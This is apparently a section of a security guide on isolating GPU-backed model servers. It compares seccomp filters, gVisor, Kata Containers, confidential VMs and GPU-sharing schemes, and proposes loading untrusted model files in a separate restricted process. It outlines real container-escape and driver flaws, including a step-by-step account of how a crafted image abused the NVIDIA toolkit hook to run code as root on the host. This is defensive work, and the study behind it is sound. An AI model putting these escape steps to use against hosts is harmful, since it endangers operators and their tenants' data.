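An ordinary container relies on three features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Namespaces give the container its own view of processes, files and the network. Control groups limit its memory and processor time. A seccomp filter blocks some of its programs' system calls.

The usual filter is fairly loose. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of ways to isolate AI-written code, cites a 2017 paper in which Docker, a popular program for running containers, blocked 44 of more than 300 system calls by default. The host's kernel handles the rest with full privileges, so a bug in its code for any of them could offer a way out of the container. Kubernetes may apply no filter at all unless an engineer adds one to the pod's specification:

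```yaml
securityContext:
  seccompProfile:
    type: RuntimeDefault
```

A container that uses a GPU also depends on NVIDIA's driver. The driver's libraries inside the container prepare work, and its kernel module on the host passes that work to the GPU. When the container starts, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit makes the GPU's device files and the driver's libraries available inside it. The toolkit does some of this as root on the host.

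*GPUnion* (2025) describes a system that uses this arrangement to share GPUs on a university campus. It reports near-native GPU speed, which is plausible because programs use the GPU directly. It also claims that no container can affect the host or other containers, but researchers have escaped containers through the toolkit several times.

### Escapes through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit

AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes an early case, CVE-2024-0132, in which a specially made container image could gain access to the host's files if the host ran NVIDIA Container Toolkit 1.16.1 or earlier. This was a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, the same kind that lets someone alter a model file between verification and loading. It affected the toolkit's default configuration, but not systems that used the Container Device Interface (CDI), a standard way to describe devices to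 containers. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* describes the same kind of flaw from early 2025 and links to reports that an earlier patch was incomplete.

Another flaw, CVE-2025-23266, involved environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it starts. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, an attack worked like this:

1. The attacker built a container image that set a particular environment variable and contained a malicious library.
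2. When the container started, the toolkit ran a setup program, called a hook, as root on the host.
3. The hook inherited the image's environment variables. One of them told it to load the attacker's library.
4. The library's code ran as root on the host.

The pod settings from the previous section would not have prevented this, because they restrict programs inside the container and the hook runs outside it. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on the variables the hook received.

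The flaw affected versions up to 1.17.7, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) gives it a severity score of 9.0. Version 1.17.8 fixed it, and operators who couldn't upgrade could turn the hook off. Wiz's *CVE-2025-23267* covers a second flaw in the same versions, in which a crafted image could make a different hook follow a malicious link.

Childs (2026) reports in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* that an IBM researcher exploited the toolkit with a single bug at a hacking contest in May 2026, while another team ran out of time. On July 1, NVIDIA published CVE-2026-24260, another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, which may or may not be the bug from the contest. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* lists toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 as affected and 1.19.1 as fixed, and gives the flaw a severity score of 8.5. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) reports that the flaw also affects NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which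 installs the toolkit on Kubernetes nodes, up to version 26.3.1.

Most of these flaws are useful only to someone who controls a container image:

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Which of the four attackers could use it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132, CVE-2025-23359, CVE-2025-23266 and CVE-2025-23267 | A malicious image that runs on a GPU node | A publisher of images, a store writer if the store is a container registry, or a neighbour who can start pods |
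| CVE-2026-24260 | Low-level access and good timing | Probably a neighbour, and perhaps others who can get an image or code onto the node |
| A flaw in the GPU driver | Code running in a container that has a GPU | All four, though the publisher, store writer and request sender must first get code to run |
| A flaw in the host's kernel | Code running in any container | All four, on the same condition |

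Someone who can only change files in the classifier's bucket can't use the 2025 environment-variable flaw, because the hook takes its variables from the server's image. Packaging models as images could make the flaw usable. KServe's modelcars, for example, run the model's own image as a container, and some nodes apply NVIDIA's setup to every container they start, so the hook could take variables from the model's image too.

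Wiz advises operators to start by patching hosts that might run untrusted or public images. A host can be attacked even if it isn't reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image.

### Flaws in the GPU driver

An attacker who already has code running in the model server can attack the driver directly. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that NVIDIA fixed 14 driver flaws in May 2026. The worst, scored 8.8, could let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges. OSG (2026), a consortium that provides shared computing for research, told administrators to start by updating shared GPU systems and machines that run outsiders' workloads.

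NVIDIA published five more high-severity driver flaws on September 30, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). Attackers later used driver flaws against NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center. The company recorded the first intrusion attempt on November 29 and disclosed the breach on December 6.

KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026) reports that the attacker reached a container, and that malicious code later turned up on some of NHN Cloud's hypervisors, which run virtual machines and keep them apart. Some customers' virtual servers had also communicated with outside addresses. NHN Cloud hasn't named the flaws, so other operators can't tell whether the September fixes would have protected them.

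Rebuilding the model server's image doesn't update the part of the GPU driver that runs on the host. An operator has to update each node, which may mean restarting its GPU workloads or the whole machine. The ticket company should test a way to move pods off a GPU node before it needs to install an urgent fix.

### Stricter system-call filters

The easiest improvement is a filter that allows only the system calls a program needs. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) builds such filters by analysing programs' code and by watching them run. Code analysis may allow calls the program never makes, while observation can miss calls it rarely makes.

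If a system call filter leaves out a call that the model server needs, the server could crash weeks after deployment. Programs send most of their GPU commands through one system call, `ioctl`, so the filter has to allow it. The filter can check a command's number, but it can't inspect data that the command points to elsewhere in memory. A stricter filter therefore protects the kernel much better than it protects the GPU driver.

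### How gVisor handles GPU calls

gVisor is an open-source sandbox from Google that puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. As *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) explains, a component called the Sentry answers the container's system calls, and another called the Gofer handles its files. The Sentry sometimes has to call the host's kernel, but a seccomp filter limits which calls it can make. An attacker who took over the Sentry would still need a flaw in one of the permitted calls.

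gVisor doesn't reimplement NVIDIA's driver, so it passes GPU commands through. gVisor's *GPU Support* describes what happens to each one:

1. The model server sends a command to a GPU device file.
2. The Sentry receives it and copies its parameters into its own memory.
3. A part of the Sentry called nvproxy translates any parameters that refer to memory or open files.
4. The Sentry sends the command to the host's driver, provided that the command is on an allowlist for that driver version.

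gVisor's allowlist blocks attacks on driver features that it leaves out, but an attack that exploits a flaw in a permitted command still reaches the host. gVisor also doesn't check the memory buffers that the GPU reads and writes. Its developers therefore tell users to keep the driver up to date with or without gVisor. gVisor may not stop a toolkit escape either, because the toolkit's privileged setup happens outside the sandbox.

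Each gVisor release works only with certain NVIDIA driver versions. If NVIDIA releases an urgent fix in a driver version that gVisor doesn't support yet, the operator has to delay the fix or run the model server without gVisor. This should be rare on Google's Kubernetes service, GKE, because gVisor supports the driver versions that GKE offers.

gVisor's documentation warns that nvproxy might not work in Kubernetes environments other than GKE, because it isn't integrated with NVIDIA's standard Kubernetes plugin. But Gardener, an open-source project for managing clusters, gives instructions for using the two together. An operator elsewhere should test the exact combination of GPU, driver and plugin. Downloading a very large model inside gVisor can also cause a crash until the operator raises a memory setting on the host.

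Sandboxes can also leak information through shared files. Two gVisor sandboxes started from the same image may use the same cached copy of a file on the host. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* shows that this sharing exposes timing differences, which may let one sandbox learn what another has been reading. For the ticket classifier, such a leak matters much less than a leak of the tickets themselves.

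### Kata Containers and other small virtual machines

Kata Containers runs containers inside a small virtual machine with its own kernel. An attacker who exploits a Linux flaw from inside the container usually gets control of that kernel and must then escape from the virtual machine.

The host can assign a whole GPU to the virtual machine. The NVIDIA driver then runs in the virtual machine, and the toolkit normally does too, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in either gains control of the virtual machine instead of the host. This is Kata's main advantage over gVisor for GPU work. A hardware unit called an IOMMU has to restrict which parts of the host's memory the GPU can access, because otherwise an attacker could use the GPU to write to memory outside the virtual machine.

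Some products instead divide one GPU among several virtual machines, which puts NVIDIA software back on the host to manage the division. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists this software as affected by a 2026 driver flaw that could let an attacker run code.

Virtual machines aren't a perfect barrier either. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports on a flaw in the networking code of the host's Linux kernel, with a severity score of 9.3. The researcher Paulos Yibelo showed that code in a virtual machine at the cloud company Vercel could read the host's memory by sending specially made packets. Vercel used Firecracker, another program for running small virtual machines, and the researcher's firm found no mistake in its configuration.

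Each packet could carry back about 32 bytes, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. Yibelo also crashed the host and took control of it on his own machines, set up to match Vercel's. Nobody has reported a real attack. Yibelo relied mainly on the language model GPT-5.6 Sol for the reasoning, so other researchers and attackers may soon find more flaws of this kind.

### Confidential virtual machines

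A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory so that the host can't read it. NVIDIA has extended this protection to some GPUs. The GPU produces a signed report on its hardware and firmware, which the tenant can check before sending the GPU any private data. This process is called attestation.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, describes attackers on the host's side who may watch or alter traffic between the processor and the GPU, or change the GPU's settings through management tools. Such attacks would concern a company that rents GPUs from a provider it doesn't trust with its model weights.

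A malicious model runs on the tenant's side, inside the confidential virtual machine. That machine holds the tenant's sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and can fully configure the GPU, so an attacker who takes it over defeats the whole protection. If a bad `labels.pkl` ran code in the classifier's confidential virtual machine, the code could read every ticket, and attestation could still succeed.

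The encryption doesn't protect the host from the model either. The host gets only the separation that any virtual machine provides. The host may also become harder to defend, because its operator can't inspect the virtual machine's memory for signs of an attack.

### Start-up time and throughput

*Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured how long several systems take to start a container when its image is already on the machine. The paper presents a rival product, Edera, but its figures for the other systems are still useful:

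| System | Start-up time | Kernel that handles the program's calls | Where a GPU driver flaw leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker | 0.57 s | The host's | The host |
| gVisor | 0.68 s | gVisor's own, with limited calls to the host's | The host, if gVisor permits the command |
| Kata Containers | 1.9 s | The virtual machine's | The virtual machine, if it has the whole GPU |
| Firecracker | 2.4 s | The virtual machine's | Depends on how it gets a GPU |

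An extra second or two could matter a lot for short tasks. The ticket classifier already spends about 14 seconds checking digests, so the extra 1.3 seconds for Kata would hardly be noticeable. Attaching a GPU probably makes Kata's delay longer, partly because the host usually must reserve all the virtual machine's memory in advance.

Throughput, the number of requests a server can handle per second, is harder to compare. In the Edera test, memory performance was very similar on every system except gVisor and Firecracker. gVisor's developers call its slowdown negligible when the GPU does most of the work, but they give no figure. This is plausible for long calculations, because gVisor handles only the commands and the GPU does the arithmetic at full speed.

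Reading files, receiving requests and tokenizing text all happen outside the GPU, so a small model with many short requests may slow down more in the sandbox. An engineer can measure this by sending the same thousand tickets to the server in an ordinary container and in the sandbox, then comparing the total time and the slowest responses.

### Sharing one GPU

Suppose the company receives 5,000 tickets a day and each takes the GPU a tenth of a second. The classifier then uses its GPU for about eight minutes a day, or 0.6% of the time, so other teams will want to share it.

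With time-slicing, programs take turns on the whole GPU. The driver gives each program its own memory addresses, so one can't normally read another's data. This separation depends on the driver, and NVD's *CVE-2026-24198* records a driver flaw that could leak sensitive memory. The programs also share the same physical memory, so one can use so much that another fails.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides some GPUs into hardware partitions, each with its own memory and computing units. On an A100 with 80 GB of memory, the smallest partition has 10 GB, which is too small for the classifier's 14 GB of weights. The next size has 20 GB, which leaves 6 GB for calculations.

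Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested ways to share NVIDIA GPUs and found that MIG provides a high level of isolation. Green Contexts, a newer method, divides the computing units with little overhead but doesn't isolate memory. Their tests were about keeping response times predictable, and a partition that prevents slowdowns may still leak data. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* cites 2023 research that found isolation problems in MIG.

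Hardware faults can also undermine the separation. *GPUBreach* (2026) presents attacks that gain higher privileges on a GPU through Rowhammer, a technique that reads memory cells repeatedly until bits in nearby cells change. Error-correcting memory can repair many single-bit changes, so operators should leave it on where the GPU has it, though it may not stop every attack.

If nothing clears a GPU's memory after a program finishes, the next program may be able to read parts of earlier requests. In 2024, Trail of Bits recovered data that other programs had left in a small, fast area of memory on several manufacturers' GPUs, though not on NVIDIA's.

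An engineer can run a basic test for data left in GPU memory. One pod fills most of the memory with a recognisable pattern and exits, then a second pod reserves memory without clearing it and searches for the pattern. Finding the pattern would prove that data leaks between pods, but failing to find it would be weaker evidence that data doesn't leak, because the test covers only one kind of memory and one driver version.

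Sandboxing doesn't fix weak isolation between workloads that share a GPU. *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), a gVisor design proposal, states that separating GPU workloads further than the driver and hardware do is not a goal. gVisor also doesn't expose the device files mainly used for MIG, so a company may have to choose between gVisor and MIG.

### Loading the file in a separate process

The model server needs the GPU and the customers' tickets, but the code that opens a model file needs neither. A company can therefore put that code in its own tightly restricted process and let it return only tensors:

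1. The server's start-up script creates a loading process with no GPU, network access or credentials. The process can read the model folder but nothing else of value.
2. The process opens the model file, even if it is a pickle, and writes each tensor to a shared area of memory with its name, data type and shape.
3. The process exits. The script confirms that neither it nor any program it started is still running.
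4. The server checks every name, type and shape against the expected architecture, then copies the tensors to the GPU.

The third step matters because a hostile process still running could change a tensor after the check. The description of the tensors must also be in a simple format such as JSON, not pickle.

If a malicious file runs code in the loading process, either directly or by exploiting a memory error in the parser, that code has no tickets or credentials to use and no device files through which to attack the GPU driver. The attacker can still try to exploit the kernel, so the process should run under a strict system-call filter or in gVisor. The filter can be strict because the process only reads a file and writes numbers, which takes far fewer system calls than handling GPUs and network requests.

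The loading process can still return sabotaged weights. It also doesn't protect the server from flaws in request handling, or from a model's own Python code if the server needs that code to compute answers. A harmful chat template would be just as dangerous as before, since it reaches the server as text.

Sandboxing only the loading process adds much less overhead than sandboxing the whole server, because the overhead ends when loading does. Starting the loading process in gVisor would add about 0.7 seconds by the measurements above, and copying 14 GB through memory at 10 GB per second would add another 1.4 seconds. After that, the server runs at full speed and can use any GPU or driver version, including MIG. The loading process can pass tensors to the server one at a time, so the machine doesn't need room for extra copies of the weights.

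For a company with a few old models, converting them to safetensors in quarantine is simpler, because each needs converting only once. A separate loading process makes more sense for a service that receives new pickle files all day.

### A choice for the ticket classifier

The ticket company controls its server image, keeps its weights in safetensors and doesn't run Python code from the model, so a hostile publisher has few ways to run code in the pod. The main remaining risks are a customer's ticket that exploits the model server and another team's compromised pod on the same node.

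The company already uses Google Cloud, so gVisor on GKE is a sensible choice. It protects most of the host's kernel with little effort. Throughput hardly matters, because even if gVisor doubled the GPU time for each ticket, the GPU would be busy for only 17 minutes a day.

The company should share this GPU by time-slicing, but only among jobs already allowed to read tickets, such as the nightly batch run. A leak between those jobs would reveal little that they couldn't read anyway. Other teams' models should run on other nodes. This also limits what an attacker gains by exploiting a driver flaw that gVisor doesn't block, because the node holds no other team's data.

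Kata would add protection against driver flaws, but with the node reserved for ticket work, it would mostly protect the company's jobs from one another. A confidential virtual machine would add even less, since the cloud provider already stores the ticket archive. The team's time would be better spent installing toolkit version 1.19.1 or later, if its nodes use the toolkit, and applying driver updates promptly.

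### A choice for a platform that hosts strangers' models

A hosting platform has to assume that some customers are attackers. Customers who can upload pickle files, Python code or whole container images can run code by design. Wiz says it used similar container escapes to reach customers' data at the hosting services Replicate and DigitalOcean. It recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, between customers.

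Such a platform should give each customer a separate virtual machine with a whole GPU, and keep the NVIDIA driver and toolkit inside that virtual machine. Before assigning the GPU to another customer, the platform should reset it, clear its memory and check its firmware, because the previous customer had almost complete control of it.

The main drawback is cost. Suppose 100 customers each use a GPU 10% of the time. Giving each customer a permanent GPU would take 100 GPUs, while perfect sharing would take ten. At $2 per GPU per hour, the extra 90 would cost about $1.6 million a year. The platform can recover much of this by shutting down idle virtual machines and giving their GPUs to other customers, but returning customers must wait for their models to load again.

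The platform could also offer a cheaper service for customers who don't need their own code. It would supply the server and accept only safetensors weights for architectures it already supports, or use a separate loading process for customers who have only pickles. Customers would then control numbers and settings but no code in the server, so gVisor and MIG-partitioned GPUs in ordinary containers would both be reasonable. I would still keep customers with very sensitive data off shared GPUs.

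Some customers may worry that the platform itself could read their weights or prompts. Confidential virtual machines can address that concern, but the platform still has to patch its hosts, restrict their network access and watch for intrusions, as the NHN Cloud breach shows.
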